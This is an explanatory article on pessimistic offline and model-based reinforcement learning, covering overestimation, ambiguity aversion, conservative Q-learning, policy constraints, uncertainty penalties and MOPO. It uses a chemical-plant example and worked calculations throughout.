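# Pessimism in offline and model-based reinforcement learning: how penalties for uncertainty keep an agent near its data

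## Learning from a fixed record, and why untried actions look too good

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. The agent usually learns by acting, observing the results, and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it trains only on a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, and does not act in the world until training ends. Because it cannot check its guesses about actions missing from the dataset, many methods are pessimistic. They choose actions using low estimates of their value, and they make those estimates lower where there is less evidence. Some methods lower the value estimates directly. Others learn a model of the environment, simulate experience inside it, and penalize simulated steps where the model is unreliable.

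Learning from a fixed record is useful where a bad experiment would be dangerous or expensive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where a half-trained program can't be allowed to treat patients, but hospitals already have records of the treatments physicians chose and what happened next. An industrial plant is a similar case, and a convenient one for introducing the vocabulary.

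### The plant and its log

An example is a chemical plant whose operators have kept an hourly log for ten years. The *state* is the temperature, pressure and flow readings at the start of an hour. The *action* is the valve and heater settings the operators choose for that hour. The *reward* is a number, such as the value of the hour's product minus the cost of fuel. The plant then moves, partly by chance, to a new state. Each line of the log records one such step, and the whole log is the dataset.

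A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The operators' combined habits are the *behavior policy*, which produced the data. The aim is to find a better policy from the same log. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares this to the position of an economist with observational data, who also has a fixed log and cannot change the assignments that produced it.

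Better means a higher *return*, the sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a plant that earns 10 every hour forever has a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ..., which adds up to 100. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy

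$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available next.

Many offline algorithms descend from Q-learning, which turns this equation into a procedure. It starts from arbitrary estimates, goes through the log line by line, and moves each estimate toward the recorded reward plus $\gamma$ times the largest current estimate at the next state. Researchers call this *bootstrapping* because the learner uses its own estimates as targets for other estimates. A real plant has far too many states to store the estimates in a table, so a neural network usually computes them instead. The network gives an estimate for every combination of settings, including combinations that no operator ever tried.

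### How the maximum collects errors

Choosing the action with the largest estimated value leads to overestimation. Suppose that in some state the plant allows ten settings, all truly worth 100, and that the learner's estimates scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, as often too low as too high. The largest of the ten estimates will average about 115, because taking the maximum selects the most favorable error. With a thousand settings, the average rises to about 132.

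Bootstrapping then carries the excess backwards in time. For the previous hour, the learner computes 10 + 0.9 × 115 = 113.5 instead of the correct 100. If the estimates at that hour scatter in the same way, the largest is about 128.5, and the target for the hour before that is about 126. The target climbs with each round and levels off at 235, more than twice the true value.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the mechanism in one inequality:

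$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Here $\zeta_k$ is the total error of an estimate after $k$ rounds, and $\delta_k$ is the error that round $k$ introduces. Training reduces $\delta_k$ only at the state-action pairs in the log. The error for an untried setting can therefore stay large, and the second term passes it to every state from which the plant can reach that point.

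In a real log the errors also differ in size, and the largest tend to be for the rarest actions. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows how badly this can go in a simple problem with one state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first action gives a reward of 1 in 99 percent of trials, and the dataset holds 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others does so in 1 percent of trials, and the dataset holds only one trial of each. About ten of those 999 single trials will have given a reward of 1 by luck, and the chance that none did is about 4 in 100,000. A learner that picks the action with the highest average in the data will therefore almost always pick one of the lucky actions, whose average is 1, and get an expected reward of 0.01 per choice instead of 0.99.

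The remedy is to compare cautious estimates instead of averages. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives 99 percent confidence that the true average of such an action is no more than about $1.5/\sqrt{n}$ below its average over $n$ trials. Subtracting this margin gives the first action a score of 0.99 − 0.015 = 0.975 and an action with one lucky trial a score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent correctly chooses the first. The deduction works only because it varies with the number of trials. As Buckman and colleagues point out, subtracting the same constant from every option would not change the choice.

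Avoiding actions missing from the dataset is not always enough, because a learner can also overrate an action that the dataset contains. *SCORE* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a good state, a bad state and two actions. The good action leads to the good state two times in three, and the bad action does so one time in three. The dataset came from the optimal policy, plus one run in which the bad action, taken in the good state, led back to the good state by chance. From that single run, ordinary Q-learning estimated a 100 percent success rate for the bad action and settled on it. A penalty for actions with little data restored the right choice.

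The same failure occurs in larger experiments with neural networks. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert data for a simulated running robot. The robot's actual returns were negative, but the estimated Q-values were enormous, and more data did not close the gap. Levine and colleagues describe a related pattern called "unlearning," in which performance improves and then collapses with further training. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this happens even with larger datasets.

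*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) reports an experiment in which two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same stream of data from a simulated hopping robot. One agent generated the data by controlling the robot, and the other only watched. The watching agent did much worse in every trial. A different starting point was enough for it to favor actions the acting agent was not taking, and it could not discover that those actions were poor. In another experiment, an agent trained only on expert data soon drifted to non-expert actions whose values its network had overestimated.

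These problems are examples of *distribution shift*, the mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those that arise under the new policy. During training, the harm comes from actions, because the states come from the log but the maximum ranges over settings that operators never used in those states. After deployment, it also comes from states, because the new policy may steer the plant into conditions the operators avoided. Levine and colleagues cite a result that holds even for a learner given the correct action for every state in the log. The best possible bound on its mistakes grows with the square of the length of the run, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the learner keeps making mistakes. If the learner could also collect correct actions for the states its own policy reaches, the bound would grow only in proportion to the length.

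### Known and unknown odds

The lower bound in the example of the thousand actions penalizes *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. Other uncertainty comes from noise in the plant that no amount of logging would remove. Economists studied how people respond to epistemic uncertainty long before machine learning researchers took it up, and their standard example uses two urns.

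Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. The first urn holds 50 of each color, and the mix in the second is unknown. You win a prize for drawing the color you name. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they must bet on red or on black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both choices, since preferring the first urn for red implies that fewer than half the balls in the second are red, and preferring it for black implies that fewer than half are black. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, although the people who make them act deliberately and by a rule that one can write down. The preference for known odds over unknown ones is now called *ambiguity aversion*.

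In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave such behavior a mathematical form, max-min expected utility. The chooser holds a whole set $C$ of probability distributions and rates each act $f$ by

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)],$$

where $u$ is the utility of the outcome, and then takes the act with the highest rating. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this as a worst-case calculation over the distributions the chooser finds plausible. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the chooser thinks the second urn may hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls. A bet on red from that urn then rates 30, a bet on black also rates 30, and either bet on the first urn rates 50.

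If a fair coin decides whether to bet on red or on black from the second urn, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. The max-min rule therefore values the bet at 50, the same as a bet on the urn with known odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler make this preference for hedging one of their axioms. The rule penalizes uncertainty only to the extent that the payoff depends on it, so an agent that follows it strictly can enter unfamiliar situations if it expects to do equally well there under every hypothesis it holds.

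In the plant, a setting with no log lines resembles the second urn, and the set $C$ becomes the set of plant models that fit the log reasonably well. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) extends the idea to sequential decisions, covering a range from ordinary averaging over candidate models to pure worst-case choice. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets a range of pessimistic offline algorithms as forms of this worst-case choice. Buckman and colleagues state the principle as "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be."

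### Why an agent that can experiment does the opposite

An online learner can still run trials, so it has good reason to add a bonus for uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty. Given the same thousand actions and the same lopsided record, if it scores each action by its average *plus* $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, the actions with one trial each outrank the good one, and the learner tries them. Nearly all give no reward. Two further failures usually push an action below the good one, so after roughly 2,000 wasted trials the learner returns to the good action and stays there. Had one of the neglected actions been better, the same trials would very probably have found it.

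Online, the bonus is useful because every overestimate leads the agent to try the action and correct the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that even accidental overestimation can help an online agent, by sending it to collect data where its estimates are poor. An offline agent can't run these trials. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains the difference in terms of *coverage*, meaning how well the data include what a given policy would do. An online agent creates coverage by exploring, but an offline agent has only the coverage that the behavior policy provided and can only protect itself against the gaps.

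That protection can also make the learner miss a better action. Suppose the well-recorded action in the example instead gives a reward of 1 half the time, and one of the neglected actions does so 99 percent of the time. The pessimistic learner takes the well-recorded action, averages 0.5 instead of 0.99, and never finds out that the other action is better.

### Three things "staying put" can mean

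Staying close to a dataset is different from leaving the world unchanged, though this last example may suggest that an agent averse to uncertainty will do both. Parts of the literature can give the same impression. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes offline methods as urging the agent to "stay close to the offline dataset", and conservative Q-learning, one of the best-known of these methods, lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data. "Staying put" can refer to at least three behaviors that need not occur together.

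Staying near the data can mean visiting only states that the data cover. A controller that keeps the reactor within the temperatures and pressures of the past ten years stays near the data in this sense, even if it does so with valve movements that no operator ever made.

Staying near the data can mean repeating actions that the data contain. The plant's operators occasionally raised the feed by one percent. A controller that does so every hour makes only adjustments of a kind found in the log, but in three days it doubles the feed and takes the plant to a load that does not appear in the log. Kumar and colleagues distinguish a policy that copies the frequencies of the recorded actions from one that only keeps to actions with a reasonable share of the record, and they prefer the second because it is less restrictive. Levine and colleagues illustrate the difference with a corridor in which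 the recorded agent nearly always steps left although the goal lies to the right. A learner that must match the frequencies does not find the best route, while one that must only keep to recorded actions can step right every time.

Finally, it can mean leaving the world as it is. Suppose the plant cools its reactors with groundwater, and the pumps lowered the water table by several meters over the ten years. The water table is not among the logged readings. A controller that copies the operators faithfully sees familiar states, takes familiar actions and keeps depleting the aquifer. Fujimoto and colleagues list what they want from an offline policy: actions near the data, states where familiar data lie, and high value. None of these criteria concerns how much the agent changes its surroundings. Stopping the pumps would preserve the remaining water, but if the operators never stopped them,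 a pessimistic method penalizes stopping as an unfamiliar action.

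## Conservative Q-learning: marking down actions the data lack

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) corrects overestimated actions by lowering their Q-values during training. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds two terms to the usual learning rule. One lowers the Q-values of actions with high current estimates, and the other raises the Q-values of actions in the log. The two adjustments roughly cancel for a high-estimate action that is common in the log, but the downward push is much larger if the action is rare there. The method adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm, and in the original experiments it outscored earlier methods on many benchmark tasks.

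### The objective term by term

In each round of training, the learner picks the estimates $Q$ that minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

Here $D$ is the log, and $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is the share of log lines for state $s$ in which the operators took action $a$. The learner concentrates $\mu$, another distribution over actions, on those with high estimates.

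The final term is the Bellman error, the only term ordinary Q-learning minimizes. It pulls each estimate toward a target $y$, which is the recorded reward plus $\gamma$ times the previous round's estimate of what the current policy would earn from the next state. Because the term averages over log lines, it pulls harder on actions that appear in more of them.

The term with $\mu$ is the average estimate for the actions the learner favors, so minimizing it lowers those estimates. The term with $\pi_\beta$ is subtracted, so minimizing the expression raises the estimates for actions the operators took, more strongly for the ones they took more often. $\alpha$ sets the strength of both adjustments.

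In the main version of the method, $\mu$ weights each action in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The first term then becomes $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, a smooth approximation to the largest estimate in the state. This term therefore mainly lowers whichever estimate is highest at that point in training.

### One state and two actions

Suppose that in one state of the plant the operators raised the feed slightly in 90 percent of the recorded hours and left it alone in the other 10 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the run ends after this hour, so the target for each action is just its estimated reward $r(a)$. The objective becomes a sum over the two actions:

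$$\sum_a \Big[\alpha\,\mu(a)\,Q(a) - \alpha\,\pi_\beta(a)\,Q(a) + \tfrac12\,\pi_\beta(a)\big(Q(a)-r(a)\big)^2\Big].$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $Q(a)$ is zero, which gives $\alpha(\mu(a) - \pi_\beta(a)) + \pi_\beta(a)(Q(a) - r(a)) = 0$. Dividing by $\pi_\beta(a)$ and rearranging,

$$Q(a) = r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the learner estimates a reward of 1.0 for raising the feed and 1.4 for leaving it alone, so it puts most of $\mu$ on leaving it alone. The calculation below uses $\alpha = 0.1$.

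| | Raise the feed | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the log, $\pi_\beta$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight in $\mu$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Estimated reward, $r$ | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Deduction, $\alpha(\mu/\pi_\beta - 1)$ | −0.09 | 0.80 |
| Resulting $Q$ | 1.09 | 0.60 |

Before the adjustment, leaving the feed alone looked better by 0.4. Afterwards, raising it looks better by almost 0.5, so the common action wins.

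It would win even if the estimate of 1.4 were exactly right. The deduction depends on how often the operators chose an action and how strongly the learner favors it, not on whether the estimate is accurate. With the same $\mu$ and $\alpha$, the estimate for leaving the feed alone would have to exceed 1.89 to win. The rewards affect the deduction only through $\mu$, so much of the bias toward the operators' usual actions remains even when the recorded rewards are wrong.

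The number of log lines does not enter the formula either. The deduction is the same whether the operators left the feed alone in 10 hours out of 100 or in 10,000 out of 100,000, although the second log gives a far better estimate. In the thousand-action example, the margin of $1.5/\sqrt{n}$ shrinks as trials accumulate, but this deduction shrinks only if $\alpha$ does. Kumar and colleagues' theory allows a smaller $\alpha$ when there is more data. In their experiments, they held $\alpha$ constant on tasks with discrete actions and let an automatic procedure adjust it on tasks with continuous actions.

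The example also shows that repeating recorded actions can differ from leaving the world as it is. The operators usually raised the feed, so the cautious choice is to keep raising it, and CQL marks down leaving the plant alone.

These numbers describe a single round with $\mu$ held fixed. In the next round the learner favors raising the feed, $\mu$ shifts toward it, and the estimate for leaving the feed alone partly recovers. Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy under the adjusted values is the one that maximizes the return estimated from the log minus $\alpha$ times

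$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right),$$

summed with discounting over the states the policy visits. In the example, that policy leaves the feed alone in 28 percent of hours, compared with 10 percent in the log. With $\alpha$ at 0.02 or less, it would always leave the feed alone. CQL therefore moves the policy some distance from the operators' habits toward what the estimates recommend, and $\alpha$ decides how far.

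A penalty based on how often actions appear in the data is a handicap when good actions make up a small share of it. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mixed data from an expert controller with data from random behavior, for two simulated walking and running robots, and trained CQL on each mixture. Its performance fell as the random share rose from 50 to 90 percent. Even the most diluted mixture held 100,000 expert steps out of a million, but the number of expert steps had also fallen fivefold, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share. To counter the decline, Zhang and colleagues sorted the steps into clusters and drew more often from the rare clusters during training.

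### What the lower bounds cover

Kumar and colleagues support the method with two theorems about underestimation. Theorem 3.1 concerns a simpler objective without the term that raises the Q-values of recorded actions. Its one-state solution is $Q = r - \alpha\mu/\pi_\beta$, which gives 0.99 for raising the feed and 0.50 for leaving it alone. The deduction $\alpha\mu/\pi_\beta$ is never negative, and if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability every Q-value in every recorded state is at or below its true value.

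Adding the raising term breaks that guarantee for single actions. In the table, the common action ends at 1.09, above its estimated reward of 1.0. Theorem 3.2 shows that if $\mu$ equals the policy, the guarantee still holds for the policy's value, which is the average of the Q-values over the actions the policy takes. If the policy in the example leaves the feed alone 90 percent of the time, its estimated reward is 1.36. The full objective gives a value of 0.65 and the simpler one gives 0.55, so both underestimate the reward, but the full objective is closer.

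The proof rests on a short piece of algebra. Because both distributions sum to one,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_\beta(a))^2}{\pi_\beta(a)}.$$

The right-hand side cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the policy matches the operators' frequencies. Zhang and colleagues identify it as the Pearson chi-square divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The total underestimate is $\alpha$ times this quantity, accumulated over future steps, minus an allowance for sampling error. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the raising term must use the operators' own frequencies, because with any other distribution the method would overestimate the value of at least one policy.

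The weaker guarantee is enough for choosing a policy, because the learner only needs to know the value of a policy as a whole. The bound is also tighter, so the learner overlooks fewer good options. The paper uses these bounds to show that, with high probability, the learned policy will perform at most a certain margin worse than the operators. The margin grows when the policy visits states with few log entries and departs from the recorded actions there.

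Both theorems assume *support*, meaning that $\mu$ puts weight only on actions that the log contains for that state. If the operators never took an action, $\pi_\beta(a)$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. In the objective, the Bellman error then has no data for that action to offset the downward push, so the estimate falls without limit. Kumar and colleagues avoid this in their derivation by assuming that every action has some share of the log, and they note that a learner can always clamp its values to the range of possible returns. An estimate at the bottom of that range is a valid lower bound but gives no information about the action.

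The support assumption is hard to meet for continuous controls such as valves, because operators rarely repeat a setting exactly. Neural networks reduce the problem by giving similar settings similar values. The theorems extend to linear approximations and to a simplified model of neural networks, but Kumar and colleagues leave a full analysis of deep networks to future work. They tested the bounds on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot by comparing predicted returns with actual ones. Full CQL's predictions were too low by 43, 11 and 7, and the simpler objective's were too low by 151, 23 and 157. A learner that used the lowest estimate from 20 separately trained Q-networks predicted returns that were too high by thousands to hundreds of thousands. These results fit both theorems, but they come from only one robot.

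### Familiar actions do not guarantee familiar states

CQL compares actions within logged states, and its objective has no term for how familiar a state is. The policy usually stays among recorded states anyway, because it favors the operators' actions, which led to those states. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can still drift into unfamiliar states after deployment.

Conservative Q-learning protects only indirectly against states that are rare in the log. Suppose the plant once ran at an extreme load for a single hour. The setting the operators used in that hour is the only one logged for that state, so a policy that copies it gets no deduction, even though it was tried only once. Only the deduction at the earlier state, where the operators rarely took the action that led to the extreme load, discourages the policy from going there. If a pump failure pushes the plant into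 that condition, or into one that appears nowhere in the log, the earlier deduction does not help.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, extended CQL to penalize unfamiliar states directly. Their method, PessORL, adds the term

$$\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\phi},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big),$$

where $d^{\phi}$ is a distribution concentrated on states that the log lacks. To find them, Li and colleagues train several models to predict the next state and measure how much the predictions disagree. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and to diverge where they are scarce. States with high estimated values also get more weight, so the penalty falls mostly on unfamiliar states that look attractive.

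Li and colleagues prove that, if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, the average value of the penalized states falls below the average value of the recorded ones. They also prove that the learned values are lower bounds, but this proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be small relative to $\alpha$, so strengthening the penalty on states may also require strengthening the penalty on actions. The proof also assumes exact knowledge of the rewards and of how the environment moves from state to state. When they allow for sampling error, the bound covers only recorded states and actions.

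They tested PessORL in two mazes, using about 1,000 expert runs that all went from the same start to the same goal. At test time, the agent began at a random point, often far from any recorded path. Averaged over three training runs, PessORL earned higher returns than CQL and the other methods compared. Because every recorded path led to the goal, an agent that moved back toward the recorded paths also moved toward its reward. The result therefore does not show how strongly the state penalty would draw an agent toward familiar states with no reward.

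Returning to familiar states can require a large intervention. If an outage leaves the reactor cold and the log has no record of a cold reactor, the PessORL penalty favors heating it to its usual range over leaving it as it is. The penalty can also be too strong. Li and colleagues report that on datasets with expert runs, both PessORL and CQL often did worse than *behavioral cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. They attribute this to values that are too low, and add that their uncertainty estimates may be inaccurate when states have many dimensions.

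### Restricting the policy

CQL changes the estimated values and lets the policy choose actions based on them. Policy-constraint methods instead restrict the policy, so that it can't choose actions far from the recorded ones even if the estimated values of those distant actions are too high.

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), introduced by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model on the log to propose actions that the operators would be likely to take in a given state. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and the policy picks the proposal with the highest Q-value. The method copies the operators if it uses a single proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives most of the weight to the lower of their two estimates. The networks tend to disagree where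 data are scarce, which lowers the combined estimate, so the policy leans toward actions that lead to well-recorded states.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simpler version, which stores its values in a table, learns a policy that matches or beats any behavior policy from any recorded state if the environment is deterministic. The log must also be *coherent*, meaning that it records what happened next from every state it contains, unless the run ended there. Under these conditions, a policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs never leaves the recorded states. This is no longer guaranteed when chance can send the plant to an unrecorded state.

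TD3+BC is a simpler policy constraint. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took a standard algorithm called TD3 and added a behavioral-cloning term to its policy update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the quantity that the policy minimizes as

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\|\pi(s)-a\|^2\big].$$

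The first part rewards actions with high Q-values, and the second penalizes the squared distance from the recorded action. Fujimoto and Gu report that this single change matched the best offline methods of the time. Distance can be a poor measure of familiarity, though. If the operators opened a valve to 20 percent in half of the recorded hours and to 80 percent in the other half, the average penalty is smallest at 50 percent, a setting they never used.

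Restricting the policy does not necessarily correct the value estimates. Kumar and colleagues tested this with BEAR, a policy-constraint method, on expert data from the hopping robot. In each recorded state, they compared the estimate for the recorded action with the highest estimate among randomly drawn actions. The best random action always had the higher estimate, by a margin that grew during training, and the policy's performance eventually collapsed. With CQL, the recorded action generally had the higher estimate, and performance did not collapse.

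### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem by never estimating the value of an action outside the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov et al., 2021) replaces the maximum over all actions with an *expectile* of the recorded actions' Q-values, a kind of average that penalizes errors in one direction more than in the other. For each state, the learner fits a value $V$, weighting errors by $\tau$ where $V$ is below a recorded action's Q-value and by $1-\tau$ where it is above.

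In the feed example, suppose the Q-values are 1.0 for the action with a 90 percent share and 1.4 for the one with a 10 percent share. The expectile is the ordinary average, 1.04, when $\tau$ is 0.5. It rises to 1.08 at 0.7, 1.20 at 0.9 and 1.37 at 0.99, approaching the best recorded action's value of 1.4. Rawat describes $\tau$ as the degree of optimism within the data support, and 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and guarding against noise.

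Implicit Q-learning therefore excludes unrecorded actions but does not penalize rare ones. With $\tau$ close to 1, an action that appears once and happened to turn out well can set the value of its state. Each Q-value averages over the next states that followed the action, which gives some protection against luck, but little when the data contain only one trial.

### Subtracting a measure of uncertainty

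Other methods estimate epistemic uncertainty and subtract it from the value. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a group of Q-networks with different initial weights. Their estimates are similar where the dataset has plenty of data and vary where it has little, so the penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation of the estimates.

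The learner applies this penalty to the next-state values in its targets. That alone did not control the estimates for unrecorded actions, so Bai and colleagues also draw actions from the current policy in recorded states and train on those. The reward for such an action is unknown, so the target is the network's own estimate minus the penalty, and training keeps lowering the estimate as long as the networks disagree. The weight on this penalty starts large and shrinks as the estimates improve.

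Bai and colleagues object that CQL penalizes all unrecorded actions equally. Their method instead bases the deduction on how much several networks disagree about an action's value. Suppose the log holds many hours with a valve at 40 percent and many at 42, but none at 41. The method would probably give 41 percent only a small deduction, because the networks should agree about it, and 95 percent a large one. This measures how well the log determines the value estimate, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty than the action's share of the log is. The method depends on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong, and Kumar and colleagues' experiment with 20 networks showed that using several networks does not by itself prevent overestimation.

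In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) subtract the uncertainty bonus that an online agent would add, an approach they call *anti-exploration*. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) treats disagreement among a group of Q-networks as another such bonus, so the method of Bai and colleagues belongs to the same family.

Where the learner subtracts the bonus matters. The obvious target is $r - b(s,a) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, with the bonus $b$ taken from the reward. As Rezaeifar and colleagues explain, this has almost no effect, because every pair $(s,a)$ in training comes from the log and its bonus is close to zero. The overestimated actions enter through the maximum, so the subtraction belongs there:

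$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big).$$

If the learner could update every state-action pair exactly, both versions would lead to the same policy, which maximizes the discounted sum of reward minus bonus. They differ offline because the log covers only some pairs.

Rezaeifar and colleagues also connect anti-exploration with policy constraints. Any bonus can define an artificial behavior policy that gives more probability to actions with smaller bonuses. Subtracting the bonus is then a limiting case of penalizing the learned policy for departing from this artificial policy. The method depends on a bonus that separates familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. In their experiments on simulated robots, a popular bonus from online exploration could not reliably distinguish recorded state-action pairs from others, so they used the error of a network trained to reconstruct recorded actions.

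Subtracting uncertainty from the reward becomes useful when training includes steps outside the log, which a learned world model can supply by simulating them.

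## Penalized world models: MOPO, MOReL and their successors

A world model of the plant takes the current readings and a proposed setting, and predicts the readings an hour later and the profit in between. A learner can use it to simulate hours at settings no operator chose, and train a policy on both the simulated and the recorded hours. Conservative Q-learning trains only on recorded states, but a simulated run can reach new ones. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) want a policy to benefit from reaching new states because the recorded states and actions may be poor ones, and because the new task may differ from the one that produced the data.

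Because the model may be wrong about the steps it simulates, MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward of each one. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead ends the simulated run at any step where the model may be inaccurate, and assigns a low reward for ending there.

### Why a planner exploits a model's errors

A planner is any procedure that searches for the policy with the highest return inside the model. Suppose the log covers reactor temperatures from 180 to 220 degrees, and hourly profit rises by 1 for every 10 degrees. A model fitted to this log may predict that profit at 300 degrees is 8 higher than at 220. Even if the catalyst breaks down at 240 degrees, the log has no data above 220 to contradict the prediction, so the planner will choose 300.

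A search over policies favors those the model overrates, just as a maximum over Q-values favors overestimated actions. The error lasts until deployment because an offline agent can't try 300 degrees and correct the model.

Errors also build up over a simulated run, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. MOPO therefore starts its simulated runs from recorded states and keeps them short, at one or five steps on the standard robot tasks. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines a drawback of short runs, which is that the learner may need values for states that appear only at the end of a run.

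Kidambi and colleagues tested planning without a safeguard in learned models of four simulated robots. At its best, the resulting policy often matched earlier offline methods. Learning was stable with the safeguard, but without it, the policy's real performance on three of the robots could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, as the planner found more of the model's mistakes.

### MOPO's lower bound

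MOPO's penalty comes from an exact expression for the error in a model's estimate of a policy's return. Let $\eta_M(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $\eta_{\hat M}(\pi)$ its return in the model. Let $V(s)$ be the real return from following $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. The derivation assumes that the model's rewards are correct and that only its next-state predictions may be wrong. To cover unknown rewards, Yu and colleagues treat the reward as part of the next state.

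Imagine a series of hybrid runs. In run $j$, the model produces the first $j$ transitions and the real plant produces all later ones. Call the expected return of this run $W_j$. Then $W_0$ is the real return, $W_\infty$ is the model's return, and

$$\eta_{\hat M}(\pi) - \eta_M(\pi) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\,(W_{j+1} - W_j),$$

because everything between the two ends cancels. This cancellation gives the *telescoping lemma* its name. Runs $j$ and $j+1$ differ in a single transition, which the plant produces in one and the model in the other. Their returns therefore differ by $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the average of

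$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V(s')],$$

where $\hat T$ is the model's distribution over next states and $T$ is the real one. Adding up the differences gives

$$\eta_{\hat M}(\pi) - \eta_M(\pi) = \gamma\,\bar{\mathbb{E}}\,[G(s,a)],$$

where $\bar{\mathbb{E}}$ is the expected discounted sum over the steps of a simulated run.

To illustrate the lemma, suppose the plant earns 1 per hour, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the model predicts that this continues forever, for a return of 10. In reality, the plant has a one-in-ten chance each hour of shutting down permanently, which the model omits. The real return is then $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.9)$, or 5.26. At every simulated step, $G$ is 5.26 − 0.9 × 5.26 = 0.526. The discounted sum of these errors is 5.26, and multiplying by $\gamma$ gives 4.74, the gap between the predicted return of 10 and the real return of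 5.26.

The learner can't compute $G$, because $G$ depends on the real values, but it can bound it. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no state has a value above $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. So $|G|$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the *total variation distance* between $\hat T$ and $T$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. In the example, the distance is 0.1 and the bound is 0.1 × 10 = 1, while the actual error is 0.526.

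Yu and colleagues then assume an *admissible error estimator*, a function $u(s,a)$ that is never smaller than the model's error at that state and action. Setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, they get

$$\eta_M(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar{\mathbb{E}}\,\big[r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the return in the model after subtracting $\lambda u$ from every reward. MOPO trains the policy to maximize this penalized return with any standard algorithm.

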